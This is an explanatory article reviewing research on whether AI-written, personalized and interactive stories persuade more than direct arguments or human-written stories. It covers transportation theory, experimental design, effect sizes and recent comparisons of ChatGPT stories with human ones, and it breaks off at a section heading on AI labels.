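# How persuasive are AI-generated and personalized stories compared with direct arguments?

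## What counts as a story, an argument and a personalized message, and how is persuasion measured?

Persuasion researchers study how messages change what people believe, favour and do. Much of their work compares arguments, which give reasons for a position, with stories, which show events happening to someone. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write both. They can also rewrite a story for a particular reader, or let the reader decide what happens next. Since about 2023 researchers have run many experiments on how far AI-written texts shift attitudes, but few have compared an AI-written story directly with an argument or with a story by a human author. Most conclusions about AI storytelling therefore come from comparing separate experiments, which requires checking what each text was and what each researcher measured.

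### One issue, four messages

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to pay for buses after midnight. All four texts below favour the night bus. The town, its people and the figures are invented.

- Argument: The council should pay for buses until 2 a.m. One worker in five finishes after the last bus has gone, and a taxi home costs more than two hours' wages. A night service would cost each household about £6 a year.
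- Story: Dan locked the restaurant kitchen at ten to midnight and ran, but the last bus pulled out as he reached the square. He walked four miles home in the rain, slept through his alarm and missed his daughter's school play. On Friday he handed in his notice.
- Story tailored to Priya, a nurse at St Anne's with a young son: Meera came off the ward at St Anne's at ten to midnight and ran, but the last bus pulled out as she reached the hospital gates. She walked four miles home in the rain, slept through her alarm and missed her son's school play. On Friday she handed in her notice.
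- First turn of an interactive story: You lock the restaurant kitchen at ten to midnight. The last bus leaves the square in four minutes, and it has started to rain. Do you run for it, ring your sister for a lift, or try something else?

An argument states a position and supports it with reasons or evidence. A story, or narrative, is a connected sequence of events that happen to particular characters. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, reduce earlier definitions to three features: causality, time and character. Dan's story has all three. Without Dan and the order of events, it would be a set of facts about late shifts. A story can be true or fictional, so Dan could be a real cook in a newspaper report or a character in a novel. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the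 light of narrative persuasion*, adds that the characters' goals and motives drive the sequence, as Dan's goal of getting home does in his story.

Personalization means changing a message to fit what the sender knows about the recipient. Meera's story keeps Dan's plot but changes the job, workplace and child to match Priya's. Some narrative researchers, whom Freeman and colleagues follow, instead use "personalization" to mean giving facts a voice or a character. In that sense, Dan's story is already personalized, whoever reads it. In experiments on language models, the word refers to tailoring a message to its recipient, which can draw on anything from age and political party to personality traits or the person's starting opinion.

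The first three texts are static, meaning Priya can read them but not change them. In an interactive format, the next part depends on what she writes. Her replies also give the system information about her, so a conversation can become tailored even if it began with no data on her. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an interactive story about public transport. The player is Alex, who is waiting outside a mayor's office with a folder of plans, and at each turn the player picks one of three moves or types another. When Alex opens the folder, one line inside gives the share of transport emissions that switching to public transit can save.

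That line in the folder is the sort of evidence an argument would use, and real messages often mix the forms. If Dan's walk home appeared in the middle of the argument, it would be an anecdote, a short narrative about one case that supports a claim in a longer message. Adding "no one should lose a job over a bus timetable" to the end of his story would give it a stated moral. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* treats stories as one type of evidence within persuasive messages, with statistics as the other. For *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* (2024), researchers turned arguments about nuclear power into a story by making features of the technology crucial to the plot. In health communication, according to *Narratives or not?*, "narrative" covers anecdotes, testimonials, public service announcements and entertainment with an educational purpose. Two studies of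 "narrative" may therefore have tested very different things, so it helps to check the actual texts before comparing their results.

### The standard experiment

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the usual study design. The researchers recruited 14,779 adults in the UK for two studies and asked each how far they supported a real petition, on topics such as nuclear disarmament or the welfare of pigs. A computer then randomly assigned about four in five to talk with an AI model instructed to persuade them to support the petition. The rest, the control group, talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Afterwards everyone answered the attitude questions again.

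With random assignment, only chance can make the groups differ beforehand. If people chose their own conversation, those already keen on the cause might pick the persuasive one. The control group shows where opinion would have stood without the message. In a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels, Rogiers and colleagues review in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, 47% of people who had read a human-written article agreed with its thesis, but so did about 24% of people who had read nothing, so the 47% alone would overstate the article's effect.

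Some researchers measure attitudes only once, after the message. Adornetti criticises research in which Nera and colleagues showed people an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy. One group answered questions about conspiracy beliefs before viewing, and the other answered them afterwards. In the first of two studies, the "before" group agreed slightly more with two of the beliefs. Adornetti suspects that this group may already have held stronger conspiracy beliefs, and recommends measuring everyone both before and after. Her concern is strongest when groups are small or not randomly assigned. With large random groups, prior beliefs even out, and a first measurement mainly makes the estimate more precise.

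Randomization supports causal claims only about what the researchers assigned. Freeman and colleagues gave some people a story and others a bulleted list, and the story readers spent an average of 3.6 minutes reading, compared with 2.3 for the list readers. Because reading time was not assigned, the researchers could not tell whether the extra minutes contributed to the story's effect. The same caution applies to transportation, the reader's absorption in a story. More absorbed readers tend to agree more with what they read, but they may have found the story absorbing partly because they already leaned toward its view.

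### Attitudes, ratings and actions

Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes (a change in belief, attitude, intention or action) from what they call proxies. The most common proxy is a rating of how convincing, engaging or well written a text seems. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), for example, 142 young adults rated 30 messages about vaping, half from an AI and half from Twitter, and ranked them from best to worst. Such rankings show which messages young adults judge effective, but not whether the messages made anyone think worse of vaping.

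Readers' ratings of how engaging a message is, or how much it seems intended to persuade, can fail to reveal its effect on their attitudes. In an experiment by Freeman and colleagues, 1,309 participants read about a fictional new drug, either in bullet points or in a story about a writer's inquiry on behalf of a sick friend, with the same facts in both. The researchers were trying to write a story that would not persuade. Readers found the story a little more engaging than the bullet points and did not see more persuasive intent in it. Yet their support for licensing the drug averaged 58.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 63.1 among those who read the bullet points. This gap may be due to wording rather than storytelling. The bullet points mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story listed blindness among the serious side effects, and the researchers suspect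 that some readers of the bullet points missed the danger.

A better-liked story might change fewer minds. A reader can enjoy Dan's midnight run for its pace and never connect it with the council's budget. Another may love it because she already supports the night bus, so her view has little room to shift. A better-liked text can persuade less even when liking and persuasion are positively correlated. Suppose three people read a story, rate it 7, 8 and 9 out of ten, and move 1, 2 and 3 points towards its position. Three others read an argument, rate it 4, 5 and 6, and move 4, 5 and 6 points. In each group, the people who liked the text more also moved more, but the argument persuaded better despite its lower ratings.

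Asking people how much they have changed is not a safe substitute either. In a study with only 43 participants, Alavi and colleagues asked whether the topic had become less important, more important or neither. They also asked participants how much they had learned, and could check those answers against a quiz a day later. People who played the story game reported learning less than people who read an essay with the same facts, but they scored higher on the quiz.

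Studies can also measure whether persuasion leads to action. In two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. How much each version of the AI changed attitudes was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it produced (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second). Exploratory analyses suggest this is because attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

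But *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which draws on a much larger body of evidence (317 studies), reports that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The newer result is too imprecise to overturn that finding, because a correlation of 0.05 across 15 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. The newer result is still a good reason not to assume that a story that shifts opinion will also raise money.

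### How large is an effect?

Many of these studies measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 and report effects in percentage points. If support for the night bus averages 53 among readers of Dan's story and 50 in the control group, the effect is 3 points. Percentage points are also used for changes in the share of people who do something. The 19.7-point effect on petition signing means that roughly 20 more people in every hundred signed, not that average opinion shifted by 20 points.

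Scales differ, so researchers often convert effects to Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average). With a standard deviation of 25, the sum for the night bus is

d = (53 − 50) / 25 = 0.12.

By the same calculation, the drug experiment's gap of 4.7 points and standard deviation of about 26 give d = 0.18. These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.12 means that a randomly chosen story reader would be more favourable than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. A small average shift can still matter in a close vote if the message reaches enough people.

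Units can differ even within one paper, so it helps to check them before comparing numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues report 19.7 percentage points for signing and 0.15 standard deviations for petition support.

Any such figure is an estimate from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 500 people in each group, the 3-point effect of Dan's story would have an interval from about −0.1 to 6.1, so the data would be compatible with no effect. With 2,000 in each group, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 4.5. With 14 in each, about as many as Alavi and colleagues had, it would run from about −16 to 22.

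A finding of "no significant difference" does not mean there is no difference. Freeman and colleagues found no significant difference in how persuasive the story and the bullet points seemed, but when they separately tested whether the two were equivalent, they could not conclude that they were.

### Four comparisons

A headline such as "AI stories persuade" could rest on any of four comparisons.

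| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human author | Who wrote the text | Form, topic, length, stated author |
| Story or argument | The form of the message | Author, facts, length |
| Tailored or generic | Whether the text fits the individual reader | Author, form, quality of writing |
| Interactive or static | Whether the reader's input changes what follows | Author, facts, form |

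In the first comparison, who wrote a text is separate from who readers are told wrote it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies the true author: 7,996 readers gave their stance before and after reading human and AI paragraphs, with an off-topic paragraph as control. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) studies the stated author. Nearly 95% of participants who saw an AI or human label believed it, and the labels had no significant effect on attitude change. Noels and colleagues, however, describe several experiments in which people judged a text less persuasive when it had an AI label. These results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes, since a label can lower people's rating of a text without undoing its effect on their attitudes.

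Studies also differ in which humans they compare AI with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the opponents included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Outperforming them is stronger evidence of persuasive skill than outperforming volunteers from an online survey panel. But the study tested conversations, so it doesn't show whether AI writes better short stories than people do.

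A result on one comparison does not settle another, and the effects may not be additive. In live debates run by Salvi and colleagues, a study also included in the review by Noels and colleagues, basic personal information about the opponent made GPT-4 more persuasive but did not help human debaters. A study of human debaters alone would therefore have missed the effect of tailoring.

The cleanest way to separate the effects of several factors is to vary them independently in one experiment. In another study from the same review, Havin and colleagues crossed human and AI persuaders with static and live exchange, which took four groups. Crossing all four comparisons would take sixteen. Each group would need about 1,100 readers to give the customary 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between any two groups, assuming a standard deviation of 25. An experiment that compares a tailored,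 interactive story by an AI with a printed story by a novelist needs only two groups, but it changes three things at once, so any of them could cause a difference between the groups.

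## How well do human-written stories persuade compared with arguments?

Psychologists were testing how well human-written stories persuade long before language models could write any. Many expected stories to persuade better than arguments, because an absorbed reader has less attention for objections. Their experiments support the claim that stories persuade, but there is much weaker evidence that they persuade better than arguments.

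### Two accounts of persuasion

In 2000, the leading theories of persuasion dealt with arguments. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) criticized their field for focusing on advocacy for half a century even though the public spent its time on novels, films and soap operas.

One of those theories was the elaboration likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which persuasion depends on how much thought a person gives a message. Suppose Priya, the nurse with the young son, reads the argument for the night bus. If she has time and cares about the question, she checks the reasons against what she knows. The claim that one worker in five finishes after the last bus sounds right, since half her ward does, but a cost of six pounds a year per household sounds too low. Her attitude then depends on whether her thoughts are mostly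 favorable, so scrutiny makes a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less so. If she is tired or indifferent, she relies on shortcuts, such as whether the writer seems to be an expert.

For stories, Green and Brock borrowed the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller, who leaves home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. When Priya reads about Dan running for the bus, her attention, feelings and mental pictures all settle on the square, the rain and the departing bus. This absorption is called transportation. While it lasts, facts from outside the story are harder for her to bring to mind, so it may not occur to her that Dan could have cycled. She may also replay events and wish he had locked up five minutes earlier.

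Green and Brock proposed three ways this state could change her beliefs. She raises fewer objections. The story leaves her with something like the memory of a real experience, and direct experience can strongly shape attitudes. She also grows fond of Dan, which gives his troubles and opinions more weight.

Identifying with a character means temporarily taking on their perspective and goals, which is different from being fond of them. Priya identifies with Dan if she wants the bus to wait as he would want it to. In 2002 Slater and Rouner extended the elaboration likelihood model to cover stories, and Adornetti describes identification and absorption in the plot as central to their version. In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) summarise why objections should become rarer. They explain that people rebut a message when they notice it and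 set out to judge it, and that a gripping story makes them less aware that there is anything to judge.

Later research suggests that readers stay connected to the real world while absorbed in a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe experiments in which viewers' attention rose at suspenseful moments and fell in between. People who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. Stories call up personal memories, and a memory that fits the plot can reinforce the story's message. If Priya once walked home from a late shift, that memory can make Dan's story more persuasive. If she has only seen night buses run empty, she may stop being absorbed and start criticising the story.

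### What Green and Brock found

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The story states no opinion about public safety or psychiatric care. The students answered questions on both subjects, then completed a 15-item questionnaire on how absorbed they had been in the story. The researchers split them into two groups at the median absorption score. The more absorbed group thought such violence was more common than the less absorbed group did. They were also more supportive of restricting patients' freedom, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

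Readers who already feared public places could instead have found the story more absorbing, so Green and Brock tested another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students were, but absorption did predict how far some of the beliefs moved. This makes it less likely that existing beliefs caused the absorption, but another trait, such as a readiness to go along with whatever one reads, could still increase both absorption and belief change.

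To show that absorption causes belief change, the researchers had to vary how absorbed readers were, and this proved hard. In a second experiment, with 69 students, they asked some readers to immerse themselves in the role of the victim's sister, as an actor would, others to pay attention, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade pupil. Absorption did not differ reliably between the groups. Several students in the word-search group said they had got caught up in the story and been unable to look for words. A third experiment, with 274 students, repeated the acting and attention instructions, but the instructions did not change absorption at all.

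The 69 students also provided the closest thing to evidence on counterarguing. Researchers usually detect objections by asking people to list their thoughts, but readers of this story wrote comments such as "Horrifying", which are neither for nor against any belief. Green and Brock therefore asked them to reread the text and circle every "false note". The more absorbed half made about 4 circles on average, and the less absorbed half about 10.5. That fits the theory, but readers circled the false notes only after they had finished the story. The causal direction is also unclear again, because finding a story implausible may keep a reader from becoming absorbed.

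Only the fourth experiment both varied how absorbed readers were and included people who had not read the story. Green and Brock switched to a shorter, less gripping story, "Two Were Left", about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe without food. Neither kills the other to survive, and a pilot rescues them. About 165 students read it, either normally or while hunting for difficult words. Another 36 read an unrelated story, and 99 read nothing. On a 7-point scale of beliefs about matters such as loyalty and friendship, normal readers averaged 4.86, those hunting for difficult words 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50. Overall, readers scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than non-readers. Calling the story fact or fiction made no difference.

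The gap in beliefs between normal readers and word-hunters is the best causal evidence in the paper, because Green and Brock set the reading task. But the word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the plot. The gap was no longer significant when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a recall test (p = 0.10), although it remained significant when they adjusted for the thoughts readers had listed (p = 0.04). The comparison with non-readers is weaker for a different reason, because most of them answered the questions at the end of an unrelated study and may not have been randomly assigned. No group in any of the four experiments read an argument, so the paper cannot show whether a story persuades better than an argument.

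Evidence that absorption causes persuasion remained sparse for years afterwards. In *Empowering Stories*, Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) cite experiments that failed to change absorption and others that changed it without a matching change in attitudes. They showed people a favourable or unfavourable review before a story with a strong protagonist. The reviews affected how much control readers felt they had over their lives, and they traced this effect statistically through absorption and identification. But a favourable review might also make readers trust a story more, so the method does not completely isolate the effect of absorption.

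### Against no message, and against an argument

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. For stories, that average depends heavily on what the comparison group received. Several of the meta-analyses below report r, the correlation between which message people received and how they responded. When the groups are the same size and effects are this small, Cohen's d is about twice r.

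Stories persuade better than no message. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined studies that compared stories with control groups and found r = 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. Rahmani and colleagues combined 63 comparisons of films, television and radio drama with either no message or an irrelevant one, and found that attitudes moved by 0.28 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as in the night bus example, these are shifts of about 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Captive audiences may account for some of the effect, since the average across all outcomes was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the confidence interval included zero.

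Stories lose most of their advantage when they are compared with other persuasive messages. Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (2015) combined 34 comparisons from 25 studies, all with a non-narrative health message as the control. The stories were more persuasive by r = 0.063 (d = 0.12, or about 3 points). Printed stories alone averaged r = 0.048, just short of significance. Rahmani and colleagues also found 14 comparisons between dramas and non-narrative messages with equivalent content, and detected no significant difference on any outcome. Their estimate for attitudes, 0.44, is large but very uncertain because its interval is so wide.

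Other researchers compare two types of evidence, one person's case and statistics about many people. This is closer to testing an anecdote than a complete story. Shen and colleagues report that Allen and Preiss (1997) found statistics more persuasive (r = 0.101). Xu (2022) found practically no difference across 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants.

| Meta-analysis | Stories compared with | Advantage of stories, in standard deviations |
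|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Control groups | 0.35 (beliefs), 0.39 (attitudes) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an irrelevant one | 0.32 (beliefs), 0.28 (attitudes) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Non-narrative messages with equivalent content | 0.44 (attitudes), interval −0.54 to 1.43 |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-narrative health messages | 0.12 (all outcomes) |
| Xu | Statistical evidence | About 0.03, not significant |
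| Allen and Preiss | Statistical evidence | About −0.20 |

The numbers differ so much because arguments persuade people too. Suppose Dan's story moves readers 8 points and an argument built on the same facts moves them 6. A researcher whose control group reads nothing will report an effect of 8, and one whose control group reads the argument will report 2. Both are right, but only the second result measures how much more persuasive the facts are when told as a story instead of an argument.

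### When stories lose

Even when the average difference is near zero, some stories can persuade better than arguments and others worse. In the health studies, individual comparisons ranged from r = −0.28 to 0.23, a wider spread than chance alone would usually produce.

Some of the worst results came from printed testimonials. Braverman's 2008 experiments, which Shen and colleagues include, compared testimonials with informational messages about weight loss and drinking. As audio, the testimonials did slightly better than the information, but not significantly. In print they did clearly worse, with r = −0.22 for weight loss and −0.26 for drinking. This may be because readers set their own pace and so have more chance to scrutinise a message than listeners do. Shen and colleagues conclude that stories work better in audio and video, but their test of the difference between channels was not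 significant (p = 0.33).

Length may also matter. Printed stories of 400 words or more averaged r = 0.071, compared with 0.007 for shorter ones. The longest had only about 1,200 words, so these experiments tested vignettes and testimonials and don't show how well a full-length short story or novel would persuade.

The aim of the message also matters. Stories had a small advantage in promoting screening and prevention, but none in persuading people to stop smoking or drinking (r = −0.008, from five comparisons). Shen and colleagues suspect that addiction is hard to change with any kind of message. If neither stories nor arguments get anyone to quit, a comparison will show no difference between them.

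How well stories persuade compared with arguments may also depend on whether the sender wants to change what people think or what they plan to do. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, found that statistics affected beliefs and attitudes more, while stories affected intentions more. They suggest that statistics appeal to reasoning, which mostly shapes beliefs and attitudes, while stories stir feelings, which matter more for intentions. If so, the council should use numbers to explain what a night bus costs and Dan's story to get people to a public meeting. But Shen and colleagues found almost the same small advantage for stories on attitudes (r = 0.060) as on intentions (r = 0.044), so the pattern may not hold generally.

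The two theories together imply another reason a story might persuade less than an argument. If absorption makes readers examine claims less closely, it helps weak claims but hurts strong ones, which would have benefited from a closer look. If a trial showed that the night bus paid for itself within a month, Priya could examine that fact and be impressed by it when it was presented on its own. Halfway through the story of Dan's walk in the rain, she might hardly notice it. A communicator with excellent evidence would then do better to state it plainly, and one with poor evidence would gain more from a story. This is only an inference from the theories, and Shen and colleagues' average cannot test it because they did not sort their comparisons by the strength of the facts.

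### Absorbing, or just easy to follow?

Stories may have an advantage because they are easier to understand, which is a simpler explanation than transportation. Bullock, Shulman and Huskey (2021) argue for this explanation, and Adornetti cites them among researchers who found stories more persuasive than other messages. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". Following a person with a goal through events in chronological order takes little effort, and readers may treat that ease as a sign that the message is sound.

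If stories persuade better than arguments because they are easier to understand, writing an argument in short sentences with familiar words should close most of the gap. If the reason is that stories absorb readers, a gap should remain however well written the argument is.

Existing experiments rarely separate absorption from ease of understanding, because a confusing story seldom absorbs anyone. Green and Brock's questionnaire for measuring absorption includes a question about whether readers could easily picture the events. Their word-hunting task could also have made the story harder to follow as well as less absorbing, and the lower recall scores suggest that it did. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare stories and arguments that readers find equally easy to understand. This would also show whether the small average advantage of stories comes from their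 form or from plainer writing.

### What an AI story would have to beat

Experiments may understate how much stories persuade outside the laboratory, because participants read or watch whatever they are given. Many people who would skip a leaflet on bus funding might read a story about Dan. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of narrative entertainment may be that it attracts large and varied audiences. If 3,000 people read the story and shift by 3 points each, while 1,000 read the argument and shift by 4, the story changes opinion more in total.

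Existing averages provide a baseline for judging an AI story's effect on each reader. They come from experiments run before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so people wrote the stories. Human stories have typically shifted attitudes by 7 to 10 points compared with no message, so an AI story with that effect would only match them. Compared with a competent argument on the same subject, human stories have averaged between no advantage and about 3 points. Even the 3 points may overstate the advantage of a fixed story written for everyone, since four of the six field studies in the average by Shen and colleagues used stories tailored to their audience or its culture.

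To show that an AI story does better than this, an experiment would need more participants than most of the studies behind the averages had. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100 participants in each group, but 27 of the 34 comparisons that Shen and colleagues combined had fewer than 300 participants.

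## Are stories written by AI as absorbing and persuasive as stories written by people?

*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) was an early test of AI stories against human ones. It compared stories from earlier persuasion studies with versions that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, wrote from those studies' descriptions and materials. Over three experiments, more than 2,000 people read a story and answered questions about it. Half of the stories were labeled as written by an AI and half as written by a person, regardless of who wrote them, as Chu and Liu explain in Stuff's *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024). This let the researchers distinguish reactions to the text from reactions to the label.

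### Absorption, objections and beliefs

Chu and Liu measured how absorbed readers were (transportation), how much they objected to the story (counterarguing), and whether they agreed with the beliefs it supported. Leaving the labels aside for now, Chu and Liu report these differences between the AI and human versions:

| Experiment | Absorption | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Lower for the AI story |
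| 2 | Lower for the AI story | Similar |
| 3 | Similar | Lower for the AI story |

The AI versions often influenced readers' beliefs as much as the human ones did. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), a press account of the research, reports that people also generally rated the AI stories as equally persuasive. Ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence than measured beliefs, but here the two are consistent.

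Published accounts of the absorption result conflict. The press account says that AI stories were worse at drawing people in, and Chu and Liu's own article for general readers says that human stories were generally more absorbing across the three experiments. But the results by experiment show that human stories were more absorbing in only one of the three. The broader statements could still be right about the direction if human stories scored higher in all three experiments, but by too little in two of them to rule out chance.

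In the two experiments where both versions were about equally absorbing, readers objected less to the AI story. In the experiment where the AI story was less absorbing, they did not object to it more. These results fit poorly with the theory that absorption persuades by reducing objections. If absorption alone determined how much readers objected, they should have objected less to whichever story absorbed them more.

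Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's fluent and logically coherent writing makes its stories seem true to life. This is close to the theory that stories persuade because they are easy to follow. If a character locked the kitchen at 11:50 p.m. and then missed a bus at 11:30 the same night, a reader would notice the contradiction and might start looking for other faults. Yet the AI stories did not clearly change more beliefs than those written by people, so giving readers fewer reasons to object may matter less than the theory implies.

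The design of the experiments limits what "as good as a human story" means here. The human stories came from research studies and were written to test hypotheses, by researchers who may not have been gifted storytellers. ChatGPT worked from descriptions of those stories and did not have to think of a premise, so the experiments tested how well it could carry out a human idea. They also used only three AI stories, and one unusually good or dull text can decide the result, however many people read it.

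### One hundred students and ChatGPT

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used 200 stories to avoid depending on a few texts. The researchers gave 100 students in Germany 50 minutes each, at computers without internet access, to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words. Each student had a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT wrote about the same 100 subjects using GPT-3.5, an older model than the one Chu and Liu used. The researchers then recruited 380 people online, gave each person one story at random, and didn't mention AI until the end.

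Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's, with averages of 4.90 and 4.65 on a 7-point scale. The difference is small (d = 0.21, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.41), and the interval only just excludes zero. The two groups of stories hardly differed on the other measures. Enjoyment averaged 4.89 for the students' stories and 4.94 for ChatGPT's, readers found both about equally original, and both averaged 3.59 for how moving or thought-provoking they were.

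Readers' scores varied as much for ChatGPT's stories as for the students' stories. Appel and colleagues had also expected scores to vary more for the students' stories, because some students write much better than others.

To find out why the students' stories were more absorbing, the researchers used a program that measures the share of a text's words in categories such as emotion or time. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The difference was largest for first-person words such as "I" and "my", at 2.8% against 0.2%. ChatGPT used more words for positive emotions (5.5% against 3.6%) and fewer for space, time and movement.

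The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups a measured feature explains. Pronouns accounted for about 0.18 points of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. The researchers think this is because pronouns, especially first-person ones, help a reader take up a character's point of view. On that view, Priya would take up Dan's perspective more easily if she read "I locked the kitchen and ran" than if she read "Dan locked the kitchen and ran."

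The pronoun explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned readers to stories, but they did not randomize which stories were written in the first person. A student who writes as "I" may also include more dialogue or more of the narrator's thoughts, and either could explain why readers are more absorbed. A direct test would compare first- and third-person versions of the same stories. If pronouns are the cause, the human advantage would be easy to remove, since anyone can ask a chatbot for a first-person story.

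Length is another possible cause. The students' stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's averaged 318. Appel and colleagues report that length did not significantly explain the gap, but they estimated that it explained 0.15 of the 0.25 points, with an interval wide enough to include none of the gap or all of it. Nearly all of the students' stories were longer than nearly all of ChatGPT's, so the data cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the author.

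### When readers preferred the AI stories

A larger experiment, published as *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026, gave the opposite result. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 adults to read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. As in Chu and Liu's experiments, the label naming the author was sometimes false.

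Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. These percentages cannot be compared directly with the d of 0.21 from the student stories.

In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to say which was which. They were right 52% of the time in one experiment and about 40% in the other. Guessing would give 50%, so the readers who scored 40% may have noticed a difference and misread it, for instance by assuming that the story they liked better was the human one. Familiarity with fiction did not help participants in these experiments, but experience with AI did. Appel and colleagues similarly found that heavy chatbot users could tell the two kinds of story apart to some extent, while people who rarely used chatbots could not.

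The AI stories may have done better than in the student experiment because the stories and the version of ChatGPT were different. Sears and Weisberg had far more readers than Appel and colleagues, so they could measure the difference between their particular stories more precisely. But they had three stories on each side instead of a hundred, and three other human stories might have beaten the same three from ChatGPT.

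Other comparisons are inconclusive. Appel and colleagues cite Raffloer and Green (2025), who found that readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 US adults, who read either a story by ChatGPT or a version to which the researchers had added metaphor, simile and vivid imagery. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better* reports no difference in how well readers followed the story, how focused they were or how emotionally engaged they felt. Both versions had the same plot, so this shows only that the added literary language did not help.

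*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* found that readers felt more empathy for stories written by people than for ChatGPT's (d = 0.24), but felt more for ChatGPT's when it wrote its story in response to the reader's own.

404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a preprint from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind that examined the texts themselves instead of readers' reactions. The researchers reported that AI stories over-explain their themes and keep to tidy plots with a single thread. A literary critic would count both as faults, but either could help or hurt persuasion. Spelling out the theme makes a story's point hard to miss, but it may also alert readers that someone is trying to persuade them. A tidy plot is easier to follow but may bore experienced readers.

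### Which studies measured persuasion?

Much of this evidence is about how much people liked a story or how absorbed they were in it. Of the main comparisons, only Chu and Liu's also examined whether the story changed readers' beliefs.

| Study | Human stories | Absorption or engagement | Beliefs or attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Liu | Taken from published research | Human stories higher in one experiment of three | AI often matched human |
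| Appel and colleagues | 100 by students | Human stories higher (d = 0.21) | Not measured |
| *Bot or not* | Three short stories | AI stories higher | Not measured |
| Son and colleagues | ChatGPT's story, edited by researchers | No difference | Not measured |

A modest advantage in absorption, for either human or AI writers, may not make their stories noticeably more persuasive. Suppose, generously, that absorption causes attitude change and that each extra standard deviation of absorption moves attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations. The students' advantage over ChatGPT of 0.21 standard deviations, if real, would then move attitudes by about 0.06 standard deviations, or 1.6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. An experiment would need about 4,000 readers in each group to detect a difference that small reliably.

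Chu and Liu's finding on beliefs also fits the evidence on AI persuasion in general. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found an average difference of g = 0.02 between AI and human persuaders. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples, so 0.02 is about half a point on the same 100-point scale. Because this average is for AI persuasion in general, it cannot show whether storytelling is an exception. It also does not include the 2026 experiment in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers in conversation.

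On present evidence, an AI story will probably change beliefs about as much as a competent human story on the same subject. But many of the human stories in these experiments came from students or from researchers preparing study materials. A professional novelist given the same brief might do much better, and newer models might also do better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

### What an AI label does to a story

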